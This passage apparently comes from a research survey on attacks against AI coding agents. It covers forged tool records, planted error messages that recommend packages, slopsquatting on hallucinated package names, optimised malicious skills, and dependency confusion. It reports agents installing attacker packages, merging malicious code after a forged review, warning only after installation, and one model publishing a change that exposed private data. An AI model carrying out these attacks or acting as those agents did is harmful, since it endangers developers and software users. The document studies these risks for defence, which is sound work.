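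The imitation doesn't have to be exact, because a model judges from overall appearance where one part of a record ends and the next begins, rather than applying fixed rules as ordinary software does. Choi and colleagues demonstrated the attack on all three coding agents. The agents asked for approval before running the command, but their explanation repeated the false claim that the maintainer had suggested it.

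The researchers mostly used other tasks to measure how often forged records work. When six models answered questions about records from services such as GitHub and Google's office tools, forged records misled them in 31% to 43% of cases. In a simulated office with email, banking and chat, forged data succeeded against an agent running GPT-5.2 in 49.1% of 108 attempts, compared with 0.2% of 935 attempts for ordinary planted instructions.

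The gap between those two rates is a reason to read safety results for newer models with caution. A model can become very good at ignoring instructions from untrusted sources and still accept false information about which sources are untrusted. The planted "Resolution" in Agentjacking benefited from the same kind of mistake, since it passed for guidance from Sentry.

Attackers can also use the same method to forge the agent's record of its own work. Choi and colleagues submitted a code change whose description imitated the output of a review step. The three coding agents behaved as if they had already examined harmless code, then merged the real, malicious change. If the project publishes software, a forgery like this could deliver the attacker's code to users without needing an error message or a package.

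### An error message that no agent followed

Bagmar and Saraf found that agents never deferred to the error messages in their test. They built a Python project whose code could stop with an error that reported a missing dependency and recommended a real but unrelated package from PyPI. The setup notes and the dependency file listed only legitimate packages. The agents had to set up the project, install what it needed and check that its main module loaded.

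The study covered nine combinations of harness and model, with ten runs each. No agent installed the recommended package in any of the 90 runs. Codex also never installed it in a set of 120 runs with prompts that ranged from no security advice to very specific advice.

The agents cited two clues in their explanations. The package was not listed in the project's dependency file or setup notes, and the project already had a module that supplied what the code was trying to load. One agent noticed that the recommendation was hard-coded in the project's error handling. Bagmar and Saraf conclude that agents are suspicious of unsolicited installation advice in program output, but much less so when the same kind of advice appears in project files.

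The result is hard to dismiss because it was the same in all nine configurations, but it covers only one message about one package. For any single configuration, ten refusals out of ten are statistically compatible with a true failure rate as high as 28%. Pooling all 90 runs lowers the upper limit to about 4%, if the configurations behave alike.

The Codex runs are also weaker evidence than they look. Codex often loaded the module already in the project, so the error never occurred. It may have seen the recommendation while reading the code, but it did not have to decide how to respond to a failure. When Codex did consider the package, it apparently avoided the attack for a mistaken reason. It said that no such package existed on PyPI, but Bagmar and Saraf describe the package as real.

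### Why the results conflict

The two studies conflict most clearly on package installations. Both tested GPT-5.4-mini in Codex and let it run commands without approval.

| | Fu and colleagues | Bagmar and Saraf |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Repair a failing test | Set up a project |
| Origin of the message | A backend run by another team | The project's own code |
| Reason to install the package | Presented as the way to fix the failure | None, because the project already had the module |
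| Package listed in project files | Apparently not | No |
| GPT-5.4-mini in Codex | Installed in 14 of 15 trials | Installed in 0 of 10 runs |
| Claude Code | Installed in 15 of 15 trials (Sonnet 4.5) | Installed in 0 of 30 runs (Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5) |

The difference is far too large to be due to chance. The choice of model can't fully explain it either, because both studies tested GPT-5.4-mini. The version of Codex may have changed between the studies, but an update would explain the difference only if it made the agent much less careful.

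The most likely explanation is that agents are more willing to install a package when their task seems to require it. In Bagmar and Saraf's project, an agent could ignore the recommendation and still finish the job. In the to-do application, the developer had asked the agent to repair a failing test, and the error message included a suggested fix. Agentjacking resembles the second case because the developer has asked the agent to deal with the report that contains the fake fix. Nobody has tested this explanation by varying only the need for a package. Agents that refused gave the lack of need as one reason, but a model's account of its reasons is not always accurate.

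Whether the project's files support a recommendation probably matters too, but it can't be the whole explanation. The agents in Bagmar and Saraf's study repeatedly noted that the package was missing from the files. Yet the package in the to-do application seems to have been missing too, since Fu and colleagues counted it as a success when an agent added the package to the project's configuration. Perhaps agents check recommendations against the files when they are setting up a project and have a list to follow, but do so less often during a repair, when they have reason to suspect that the list is incomplete. In the 0DIN case, the setup notes and the error message agreed, so an agent that compared them would have found nothing wrong. This explanation is also untested.

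The two studies disagree most directly about the effect of the channel. Bagmar and Saraf attribute the refusals to the advice coming from program output instead of a project file. Fu and colleagues found that the same text was far more persuasive as a live response than as a document. Only Fu and colleagues ran an experiment that isolated the channel, so their finding deserves more weight. But their experiment did not include package installation, and it used two models that are no longer among the newest.

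The two findings may be compatible. The message in Bagmar and Saraf's project came from code that the agent could open and read. A backend run by another team is harder to inspect, and it may have requirements that the project's own files omit. If agents trust an outside service more for that reason, their trust depends on whether a message comes from local code or a remote source, not on whether it appears in program output or a file. Neither study compared a local error with a remote one.

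Some of the variation still comes from the model and the harness. In Shah's trials, the same planted logs misled Llama 3.3 86% of the time, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 never requested the planted command. In the tests by Fu and colleagues, moving from a research harness to a commercial product cut attack success by a quarter or more. The newest models in Bagmar and Saraf's study, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, are newer than any model Fu and colleagues tested, so the refusals may partly reflect progress. But Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller model, refused just as consistently, which suggests that the scenario was easy.

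None of the four controlled studies tested Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, so their rates cannot be used as estimates for the strongest public models in December 2026. Newer models may well be less likely to follow planted fixes, but the results on forged authors are a reason not to assume so.

### An experiment that could settle it

A better test would keep one project, one harmless test package and one error message, and change the suspected causes separately:

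- **Need:** the failure either disappears without the package or persists until the agent finds another repair.
- **Support:** the project's files either list the package or omit it.
- **Origin:** the error comes either from the project's own code or from a remote service.

This gives eight versions of the same repair. Each version should run on several models, including the newest, and each model should run in more than one harness. The researchers would have to confirm that the message reached the prompt, which would avoid the problem with the Codex runs. They would also have to record whether any warning came before or after the installation.

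About 50 runs per version would be enough. If no agent installed the package in any of them, the true installation rate would probably be below about 7%. The test should also include a matching set of real errors with legitimate fixes, because an agent that refuses every recommended package would look safe but be of little use for repairs.

If agents install the package mainly because they need it to finish the task, they should install it far more often when the failure persists, wherever the error message comes from. If the message's origin matters more, an error from the remote service should lead agents to install the package even when they could finish without it. If agents refuse unless the files list the package, error messages alone would pose less risk, but the risk would then come from anyone who can edit those files.

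## Fake packages under names the agent invents

An attacker can exploit an agent's error fix without writing an error message. When an agent tries to fix a missing dependency, it may name a package that does not exist, a mistake researchers call package hallucination. In slopsquatting, an attacker registers a name that models tend to invent, so that an agent that acts on its own guess installs the attacker's code.

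The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker asks a model many ordinary programming questions and notes any package names that the registry does not hold.
2. The attacker registers one of those names and uploads a malicious package under it.
3. A developer's agent, working on a similar task, invents the same name and installs the package.

The attacker doesn't need to contact the developer or tamper with the model.

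### The first test and the origin of the term

Bar Lanyado, a researcher at the security company Lasso Security, described the problem in 2023 and later tested it. Willison reports in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that Lanyado put 2,500 questions to several models. The answers repeatedly included instructions to install huggingface-cli, supposedly the command-line tool of the AI platform Hugging Face. The real tool was an optional part of a package with a different name. Lanyado published a harmless package as huggingface-cli, and it had 30,000 downloads within three months. Dark Reading's *Pervasive LLM Hallucinations Expand Code Developer Attack Surface* gives a figure of more than 32,000.

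Some of those downloads came from automated systems that copy and scan new packages. Others may have come from people who guessed the name without being misled by a model, since the tool's own command was huggingface-cli. The test is still good evidence that a plausible wrong name can attract a lot of downloads.

The term "slopsquatting" came later, from a conversation in April 2025 between the developer Andrew Nesbitt and Seth Larson, who works on security at the Python Software Foundation. Nesbitt said the attack needed a good name, Larson suggested this one (after "typosquatting"), and Nesbitt posted it online. They had been discussing the logs that registries keep of requests for packages that do not exist. These logs are sensitive because they record names that people tried to install, so a leak would show attackers which names are worth registering.

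### Why models invent names, and why the names repeat

A language model produces a package name by predicting likely text. It does not look the name up unless the harness provides a way to do so and the model uses it. Package names follow conventions, so a model that has seen many real ones can easily invent one that looks right.

In *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), presented at USENIX Security in 2025, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues made the first large measurement of how often models invent package names. They gave 16 models questions from Stack Overflow and questions that another model had written from descriptions of popular packages. The resulting 576,000 code samples yielded 2.23 million package names, of which 19.7% did not exist. Commercial models invented 5.2% of the names they gave, and open models 21.7%. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because the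 models were the leading ones of early 2024.

Most of the invented names were not misspellings. Only 13.4% of those for Python were within two characters of a real package's name, while 48.6% differed by six or more. Some came from confusion between languages, since 8.7% were the names of real JavaScript packages. Almost none (0.17%) came from models recalling packages that had since been removed from the registry.

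Spracklen and colleagues restricted the models to their likelier word choices, and the rate of invented package names did not fall, so randomness in word choice is not the main cause. A wrong name can be the model's most likely output, in which case the model will probably produce it again.

The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts, and in none of them for 39%. An attacker can therefore find the names that recur by repeating a prompt. The test reused each prompt word for word, but developers phrase their requests differently, so a name that came back in all ten runs may appear less reliably in practice.

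The invented names were much less consistent from one model to another. About 81% were unique to one of the 16 models, so an attacker in 2024 would usually have had to target the users of a particular model.

### How a missing-module error invites a guess

Spracklen and colleagues gave each code sample back to the model that had written it and asked which packages the code needed. They asked the model because import names do not reliably identify packages. A developer might do the same after an error, though the study did not show the models any errors.

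An agent has the same problem with missing-module errors, as in the Pillow example. If it copies the import name into an install command, it requests a package under a name that the module's developers may never have registered.

The agent may also have invented the module's name when it wrote the code. Python gives the same error for an invented module as for a real one that isn't installed, so the agent may search for a package when it should correct its import line. An attacker who has registered a package under that name can include a module that makes the error go away.

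### Rates for newer models

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeated the measurement in April 2026 with the same prompts and five newer models, collecting 199,840 answers, each to a single prompt. For a revised version in November, Churilov checked the package names against the live registries in two rounds and compared each package's creation date with when the model had named it.

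| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Generations with an invented name |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 2.2% |

GPT-5.4-mini is worst on the first measure and best on the second because it gave no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts. Depending on the model, between 3.9% and 5.9% of Python generations contained an invented name, compared with about 1% or less for JavaScript.

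Churilov concludes that the newer models are about as good as the best commercial models of 2024. But Churilov took package names from import lines and install commands, while Spracklen and colleagues mostly asked the models to list the packages they needed. The similar rates are therefore weak evidence that models stopped improving.

The revision also stopped counting some correct import lines as inventions. Earlier versions of the study had counted them because the module's name differed from the package's. This was the largest of several corrections that together lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. Churilov was right to remove these lines from a count of what models invent, but they can still be dangerous if an agent uses the import name to install a package while fixing an error.

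Other models do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) covers eight models, some of them very small. On average, the eight invented 24.7% of the Python packages they named. A developer who runs a small model on a laptop should not rely on the rates in the table.

All five models Churilov tested invented the same 104 names, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm, so an attacker who registers one of them could reach users of several companies' models. Churilov suggests that the models learned the same mistakes from the same public material, such as tutorials that refer to a package by an informal name. Outsiders cannot register all 104, because four of the npm names begin with a prefix that belongs to an existing organisation and PyPI's rules block some names. About half of the 104 are one character away from the name of a registered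 package, so a typosquatter might choose some of them without consulting a model.

### Whether publishing the names helped attackers

Churilov initially intended to keep the shared names private. On April 30, 2026, a day after sending them to PyPI's security team and the security company Socket, Churilov accidentally put the list in a public code repository, where it stayed until November 7. The accident created a natural experiment on whether publication helps attackers. If it does, they should have registered the published names more often than similar names that stayed private.

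For the main comparison, Churilov used names that exactly four of the five models had invented, and matched the published and private groups on name length and how often the models gave each name. None of the 87 published names had been registered, compared with 2 of the 101 private ones. Among all invented names, 1 of 104 published names and 24 of 2,178 private ones had been registered, or about 1% of each group.

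This is some evidence against a large effect, but a moderate one remains possible. The 95% confidence interval includes increases of up to 2.5 percentage points, which would more than triple a rate of 1%. Few people may have noticed the list, since an archived copy had only 20 downloads. Attackers can also find the names themselves. Churilov estimates that querying all five models cost about $1,160, and uploading a package is free.

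Most of the 25 registrations are hard to interpret. One carried malware, which npm removed. Two were empty, and the publisher of one said it was reserving the name. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22. Some may be ordinary projects that happen to have the same name, and others may belong to researchers or defenders. In a forum thread called *Slopsquatting for the common good*, Python developers have debated registering invented names to protect newcomers.

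Churilov also found that the models suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the study. Thirteen were on npm, which has replaced the malicious packages with placeholders that it controls, so an attacker cannot simply register those names again. Churilov's description of such names as natural targets for slopsquatting therefore goes too far for these 13. The other ten were on PyPI, where the malicious packages are gone. The earlier attackers may have picked any of these names for reasons unrelated to AI, such as their similarity to a popular package.

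### A worked estimate

In Churilov's figures, 2.2% to 3.4% of generations contain an invented package name, or 220 to 340 in every 10,000. If 1% of those names have since been registered, roughly 2 to 3 in every 10,000 generations name a package that an agent could install.

The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- The developer's requests resemble the study's prompts. Rates were lower for real Stack Overflow questions than for questions that a model had written.
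- Each affected generation contains one invented name.
- Registered names come up as often as unregistered ones. Attackers would prefer common names, which would raise the figure.
- The agent tries to install every name it invents, without checking it.
- The registrations cover about six months. More names will be taken over time.

Installing one of these 2 or 3 packages would not necessarily do harm. Churilov confirmed malware under only one of the 2,282 invented names. At that rate, 10,000 generations would lead to a malicious package about 0.10 to 0.15 times, or roughly once every 67,000 to 104,000 generations. If all 22 uninspected packages were malicious, the figure would be close to 2 to 3 per 10,000. The true figure is probably much nearer the lower estimate, but there isn't enough data to be sure.

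An average can also understate what one careful attacker could achieve. The 104 shared names accounted for 2,699 mentions, so each appeared on average about 1.3 times per 10,000 generations. An attacker who registered one of them could expect around half as many hits as the first estimate gives for all registered names together. This rate is low for any one developer, but coding agents handle a very large number of requests.

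### Whether a failed installation protects the developer

These estimates may overstate the rate for coding agents, which, unlike the models in these tests, can search the registry, read the project's files and see that an installation has failed. Churilov did not test such agents and acknowledges that looking packages up could eliminate the invented names. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses*, giving the models retrieved information about packages cut the average Python rate from 24.7% to 11.5%. An agent that can also test its answer should do better.

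A failed installation is a good safeguard as long as nobody has registered the invented name. Bagmar and Saraf saw this in a Rust project whose setup notes misspelled a package name. The name was unregistered, so the build failed, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 corrected the spelling without reasoning about security. If an attacker had registered the name, the models would have had no failure to respond to.

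Searching the registry has the same weakness if the agent only checks that the package exists. *Package Hallucinations* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama et al., 2025) calls this an illusion of verification. Once the attacker registers the name, the search finds it, and the attacker can add convincing documentation and a matching GitHub project. The agent would need evidence that is harder to fake, such as a link from the official site of the project it is trying to use.

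A model's own memory may be more useful than a registry search, because registering a package does not change what the model learned in training. When Spracklen and colleagues asked four models whether particular packages were valid, three of them correctly flagged more than 75% of the names they had invented. An agent that checked names this way before installing anything might catch a fake package that passes a registry search, but it would also flag some real packages, especially new ones.

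Agents sometimes guess the right package name. Bagmar and Saraf ran a control in which a project imported Celery, a popular library for running background tasks, but the project's documentation did not name any package to install. All seven models worked out the right name from the code in every run. This is a reason not to apply the rates from bare models directly to agents, but the case was easy because Celery is well known and its import name is the same as its package name. A less familiar library whose two names differ would be a better test.

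Nesbitt suggests a harder case that combines slopsquatting with dependency confusion. A model may have learned the name of a company's internal package from leaked code, or may invent a name that happens to match one. If an attacker has registered that name publicly, an agent at the company might install the public package to fix a missing-module error. Nesbitt calls the idea speculative and knows of no real case.

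### Steering the choice of name through skills

Instead of waiting for a model to invent a package name, attackers may be able to use a malicious skill to change which packages it names. A skill is a reusable file of instructions, such as a team's coding conventions or preferred libraries, that an agent loads for many tasks. Developers share skills through public marketplaces and project templates. Two studies from May 2026 tested this attack.

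In the first, *Trust Me, Import This*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tried to make models choose one particular package, an attack they call Dependency Steering. They began with a harmless skill and had a language model write an addition in the style of a company security policy. They then ran ordinary programming requests with the altered skill, scored how fully the answers adopted the chosen package, and used the most successful approaches to write the next version.

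The table compares the result with that of a skill that simply recommended the package. It shows how often each model named the attacker's package when asked questions based on long-popular Python libraries.

| Model | Simple recommendation | Optimised skill |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1% | 78.6% |
| Phi-4-mini | 11.7% | 35.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 66.7% | 89.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 61.3% | 93.6% |
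| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 87.5% | 100% |

Optimised skills worked less often on popular Stack Overflow questions, succeeding 21% to 62% of the time. They often worked on models other than the one used to develop them. They could also override a model's tendency to correct spelling. When the attacker's package name misspelled that of a popular library, a simple recommendation never worked on the 14B model, but an optimised skill worked 74% of the time.

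The success rates are upper limits, because Liu and colleagues turned off the parts of their scoring that rewarded subtlety. The attack failed completely when they removed the package's name from the skill or disguised it heavily, so a successful attack would leave a name that a careful reader could find. The study used only open models, which were old by late 2026, and measured whether the models named the package, not whether an agent installed it.

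In the second study, *Harmless Yet Harmful* (Hsu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the researchers wrote skills that encourage a model to be imaginative and thorough, without naming any package. This sounds like harmless advice, but it makes the model more likely to name packages it is unsure about. The attacker then registers the names that come up most. To make the skills, the researchers repeatedly edited an ordinary skill and kept the versions that produced the most invented names.

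The best version raised the share of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's answers that contained an invented package from 3.5% to 57.8%. The effect on other models was usually smaller. A skill developed on the Qwen model raised the share for GPT-5, a commercial model, from 1.3% to 29.3%, so the attack is not limited to open models.

Hsu and colleagues also ran the skills in three coding harnesses and recorded how often the agent went ahead with an installation. They also tested a subtler rewrite of the skill, designed to look natural to a reader.

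| Harness | Ordinary skill | Optimised skill | Subtler rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 3.3% | 90.8% | 38.1% |
| OpenCode | 1.1% | 60.3% | 28.0% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 82.3% | 42.5% |

Even without an attack, the first column is useful as the closest measurement so far of how often an agent tries to install a package it has invented. The rates are similar to Churilov's for single answers, which suggests that being able to run commands does not by itself prevent the mistake. The study's default model was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, though, so the Claude Code row probably describes that model in Anthropic's harness, and Claude itself might do better.

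The optimised skill also looked less harmless than the study's title suggests. Ten computer science students rated its suspiciousness 5 out of 7 on average, and half of them said they would not use it. All ten said they would use the subtler rewrite, which was less effective but still led to installation attempts in 28% to 43% of cases.

Unlike ordinary slopsquatting, both attacks require the developer to load the attacker's skill first. The neutral version also requires the attacker to register the invented packages, which do not exist until then. The optimised skill would make this easier by giving the attacker more repeated names to choose from. Under that skill, 54% of the invented names were unique, compared with 74% under the ordinary one.

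## What agents check before they install a package

An agent can stop an attack by checking a bad package before installing it, whether the package came from an error message, an invented name or an altered project file. Bagmar and Saraf ran the most detailed test of whether agents do this. Their agents refused every package that an error message recommended, but did much worse when the attack was in the project's own files.

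Bagmar and Saraf define a secure installation by three properties:

- **Authentic:** the package comes from a source the developer trusts, not from an attacker's server.
- **Intended:** the package is the one the developer needs, not another with a similar name.
- **Safe:** the requested version has no known, unpatched security flaw.

A package can have two of these properties and lack the third. For example, an attacker's server can supply a package with exactly the right name. The three properties are only a minimum standard, because a package can have all of them and still be malicious, as the tampered LiteLLM releases were before anyone noticed.

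None of the four harnesses in the study checked any of the properties automatically, so catching an attack depended on the model's own reasoning.

### Twelve altered projects

Bagmar and Saraf built twelve small Python projects with working code and put one attack in each. Their imagined attacker changes only a project's documents and settings, for example by proposing an edit to its setup notes on GitHub. The attacks fall into five classes:

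- **Name (six projects):** the files misspell a package's name or use a plausible alternative spelling.
- **Source (three projects):** the files tell the installer to search an attacker's server as well as PyPI.
- **Version (one project):** the dependency file requires a version with a known flaw.
- **Configuration (one project):** a setup script changes the installer's settings so that it searches the attacker's server.
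- **Program output (one project):** an error message recommends the package.

Every agent received the same request to set up the project in a separate Python environment and check that its main module loaded. The request did not mention security. The study covered nine pairings of harness and model. All runs took place in June 2026, with nobody present to approve commands.

After each run, a program listed which packages and versions the environment contained and where they came from. An agent caught an attack only if it avoided or flagged the package before installing it. The researchers had not registered the misspelled names, so those installations failed. They still counted these attempts as compromises, because a real attacker would have registered the names.

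### What the agents caught

The table shows how many attacks each pairing caught in six of the tests. "Local server" and "external server" are two versions of the same attack, in which the setup notes send the installer to an unknown source on the developer's own machine or on the internet, respectively.

| Harness and model | Obvious misspelling | Alternative spelling | Dependency confusion | Local server | External server | Vulnerable version |
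|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 30/30 | 30/30 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 0/30 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 29/30 | 19/30 | 10/10 | 3/10 | 0/10 | 0/30 |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 30/30 | 23/30 | 10/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/30 |
| Copilot, Opus 4.8 | 30/30 | 30/30 | 10/10 | 1/10 | 10/10 | 0/30 |
| Copilot, Sonnet 4.6 | 30/30 | 25/30 | 10/10 | 0/10 | 10/10 | 0/30 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 30/30 | 29/30 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/30 |
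| Codex, GPT-5.3-codex | 30/30 | 29/30 | 1/10 | 3/10 | 0/10 | 0/30 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4-mini | 30/30 | 30/30 | 2/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/30 |
| Cursor, automatic choice of model | 29/30 | 2/30 | 2/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/30 |

Agents almost never fell for an obvious misspelling such as "tranformers". Alternative spellings fooled them more often, because a name like azurecore looks like a reasonable way to write azure-core. Cursor tried to install the wrong name in 28 of 30 runs, while GPT-5.4-mini and Opus never did. Model size doesn't explain the differences, since Haiku did better than the larger Sonnet. Each of the ten alternative spellings fooled at least one pairing.

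The agents also caught package names with swapped letters in a project's pyproject.toml file in all 270 runs. Bagmar and Saraf suggest that installing from such a file forces the agent to read the names in it. This isn't true of all dependency files, because an agent can pass a whole requirements.txt file to the installer without reading it. In another test, the requirements.txt file contained 377 misspelled names, and agents caught the attack in only 44 of 90 runs.

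That habit also helps an attacker hide an untrusted source. When the requirements.txt file itself directed the installer to the attacker's server, agents caught the attack in 25 of 90 runs. Agents that read the file line by line tended to notice it.

Agents sometimes read the relevant file and still missed the attack. In the configuration attack, Haiku often quoted the altered settings but mistook the attacker's server for part of the company's internal systems. Opus followed the same settings to the package, unpacked it and refused to install it.

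Opus caught the local server in a similar way. It downloaded the package without installing it, read the code and found that the code searched the environment for passwords and keys. This is a good check, but it worked partly because the malicious code was easy to read. A real attacker could disguise the code or have the package fetch the harmful part later, as in the 0DIN demonstration.

Bagmar and Saraf think that agents are better at checking package names than package sources because of their training data. Security advisories often list packages with misspelled names, while adding a second package source is a routine step with few well-known abuses. For example, the address from which PyTorch, a machine-learning library, distributes some of its files appears in more than 10,000 requirements.txt files on GitHub, by a rough count that includes copies. Their explanation is plausible, but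 they did not test it.

The name and version tests are stronger evidence than the others because each covered ten different packages. For most of the other attacks, the researchers built one project and ran it ten times. Those runs show how consistently an agent behaves on that project, but not whether it would do as well on another. Small differences between pairings also mean little, since a score of 6 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate from 31% to 83%.

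### How dependency confusion works

Dependency confusion exploits the way an installer chooses between two sources that offer a package with the same name. In Bagmar and Saraf's version, the attack goes as follows:

1. The project needs an internal package that isn't on PyPI. The setup notes therefore tell the installer to search an additional server as well.
2. The agent adds the server, since the installer can't find the internal package without it.
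3. The same command installs pytest, a popular testing tool. PyPI has the real pytest, and the attacker's server has a fake one labelled version 99.0.0.
4. The installer compares the version numbers and takes the higher one, which is the fake.
5. The agent checks that the project works, and the attacker's code runs.

The agent accepts the additional server to get one package. Following its own rule, the installer then gets pytest from that server too, without the agent deciding that it should.

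NVD's *CVE-2018-20225*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, describes the better-known form of the attack, in which the attacker imitates a company's private package on the public registry. The installer pip installs the version with the highest number, even if the user wanted the private package. This works only if nobody has already taken the package's name on the public registry. In Bagmar and Saraf's version, the attacker controls the additional server and can imitate any public package, however popular, but has to get the server's address into the project.

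People disagree about whether pip has a flaw, and the database marks the entry as disputed. The documentation for Pipenv, another Python installation tool, quotes pip's warning that the option is unsafe for finding private packages.

A package name identifies a project only within one registry. As a Python design proposal explains, an installer that finds the same name in two registries can't determine which one to trust, or whether both packages belong to the same project. Choosing the higher version number is a sensible way to get the newest release if both sources are trustworthy, but it is unsafe when one source is unknown, because anyone can label a package version 99.

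Python's *PEP 766* describes an alternative in which the installer gives some sources priority over others. The installer gets the real pytest if PyPI comes before the attacker's server, and the fake one otherwise. But if an attacker has imitated a company's private package on PyPI, the company's server would have to come first.

According to the same proposal, a newer installer, uv, calls its version of pip's rule "unsafe-best-match". Bagmar and Saraf's request told agents to create the environment with uv, so which rule applied may have depended on the commands each agent chose. They use pip's rule to explain the attack, and they recorded that the fake pytest executed in every failed run.

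Every Claude Code and Copilot pairing caught this attack in all ten runs, while the Codex pairings and Cursor usually missed it. Some of the successes may have been accidental, because agents sometimes split the installation into separate commands, which can keep the fake pytest out. Bagmar and Saraf found that the agents did this to avoid version conflicts, not to guard against a suspicious package.

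### The same model in a different harness

Bagmar and Saraf ran the same model on the same project in Claude Code and in Copilot's command-line version to measure the effect of the harness. The table also includes three comparisons from their wider results.

| Model and attack | Caught in Claude Code | Caught in Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, local server | 10/10 | 9/30 |
| Opus 4.8, external server | 10/10 | 10/10 |
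| Sonnet 4.6, external server | 0/10 | 10/10 |
| Sonnet 4.6, altered installer settings | 10/10 | 0/10 |
| Sonnet 4.6, two tests of misleading names | 37/60 | 55/60 |

Opus caught the local-server attack in every run with the other harness, but in less than a third of runs with Copilot. The order reversed for Sonnet and the external server, where Copilot caught every attack and the other harness caught fewer. Both differences are far too large to be due to chance.

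The Opus result is less worrying than it looks, because Opus caught the attack every time in both harnesses on the external server, which is closer to what a real attacker would use. Bagmar and Saraf excluded the local server from another part of their study because an agent can reasonably mistake it for a developer's own copy of a registry. Sonnet's failure in Claude Code is better evidence of a practical risk.

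The experiment shows that the harness affects the results, but not which part of the harness is responsible. Bagmar and Saraf attribute Claude Code's results to a pause before each command, which gives the model a chance to reject a suspicious one, and Copilot's to security advice in its standing instructions. The explanation for Claude Code is doubtful because no person was there to approve or refuse anything. The two harnesses also give the model different instructions and tools, any of which could explain the difference.

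A better model still helps. In Claude Code, Opus caught every attack except the vulnerable versions, and no other pairing of agent and model did as well. But Opus did less well in Copilot, where it missed the source hidden in requirements.txt in seven of ten runs. A developer therefore can't assume that a stronger model will solve the problem.

A good result with one model doesn't make the whole product safe. Claude Code was part of the study's best pairing of harness and model, but with Sonnet or Haiku it installed from the external server in every run. A security score applies to one model in one harness against one attack, and an update to the model or the harness could change it.

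Developers may not notice these differences in ordinary work. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three harnesses on programming tasks. On 45 hard tasks, switching harnesses typically changed 13% of the outcomes, and so did running the same harness again. Some models were exceptions, but no harness was consistently better. A developer who chooses a harness by how well it completes tasks would learn little about its security.

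*V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong et al., 2026) measured ability and safety on 212 risky programming tasks, each paired with a harmless version for comparison. A task counted as harmful if the agent caused the harm in any of four attempts. The model GLM-5.3 passed 96.2% of the harmless tasks both in Codex and in a minimal harness called mini-SWE-agent. In Codex, it caused harm on 77% of the risky tasks it was able to do, compared with 28% in mini-SWE-agent.

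One likely cause is that Codex's standing instructions tell the model to keep going until it has solved the problem. In one run, the model Kimi K3 recognised that a requested change would expose private data and considered stopping. It then reasoned that its instructions did not allow it to stop and ask, and published the change. In another run with the same instructions, it stopped. The instructions can therefore influence a close decision, though Feng and colleagues did not test them separately from the rest of the harness.

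### Warnings that come after the installation

In the four main name tests, agents fell for a wrong name in 91 runs. In 68 of those runs, the agent noticed and flagged the problem, but only after it had tried to install the package.

If the package contains install-time code, the warning comes too late, because the code may already have copied the developer's passwords and keys. Removing the package doesn't undo that. A prebuilt package would have been little safer in this study, because the request included loading the project's main module right after installation. A late warning can still prompt the developer to cancel the stolen credentials.

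Late warnings may also be rarer in real attacks than in this study. Here, installation failed because the package name was unregistered, and that failure may have led the agent to look at the name again.

A warning can still help after an agent installs a vulnerable version, because the flaw does no harm until someone exploits it, usually in software already in use. A developer who reads the warning can upgrade before release. In Claude Code, Opus installed the vulnerable version in all 30 runs but then named the flaw in 28 of them. In Copilot, it installed the version and then named the flaw in 15 runs. The other seven pairings of agent and model installed the vulnerable versions without mentioning a flaw.

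The score of 0 out of 30 is therefore too harsh on Opus. The developer's files required that exact version, and changing it without asking might have broken the project. The installations without a warning were failures, but installing the version and clearly warning the developer is a reasonable response to a dormant flaw, even if warning first would be better.

The agents didn't mention these flaws during setup, although the models could describe them when the researchers asked directly. Similarly, Sonnet installed a malicious package from the local server in ten runs, but recognised the problem every time when asked for a security review afterwards.

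### Results for npm and Cargo

Bagmar and Saraf repeated some of the attacks on npm and on Cargo, the package manager for Rust, using Opus and Sonnet in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex. The results were similar to those for Python. Sonnet and GPT-5.5 silently installed packages from an untrusted npm registry, whether it was local or external. Opus refused to install from the external registry, but installed from the local one and warned afterwards. On Cargo, Opus again warned too late, and the other two models didn't warn at all.

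In an npm test with a misspelled package name, only Opus caught the misspelling. The npm results predate npm 12, which by default would have skipped the install script in the malicious package used in the registry test.

A separate experiment tested whether agents pass on warnings from the installer. Opus and GPT-5.5 each had to create a new project and install 20 vulnerable versions in each of the three ecosystems. Both models installed every version. The installers for Python and Rust print nothing about known flaws, and neither model mentioned any in those ecosystems. npm prints a security report after installation, and Opus passed the warning on in all 20 cases, but GPT-5.5 in only one.

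Opus did not comment on the flaws in the 20 Python packages, which is surprising because it had named the flaw in 28 of 30 runs in the main study. Many of the flaws may have been newer than its training data, since the list for this experiment came from a 2026 collection of advisories, while the flaws in the main study dated from 2020 to 2024. Being told to install a particular version may also have made Opus less likely to comment on it. In either case, an agent that relies on its training data is less reliable than one that looks up current advisories.

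### Which versions agents and people choose

Bagmar and Saraf had no human comparison group. A person following the same setup notes might also have installed from the attacker's server, so the study can't show that agents are more careless than people.

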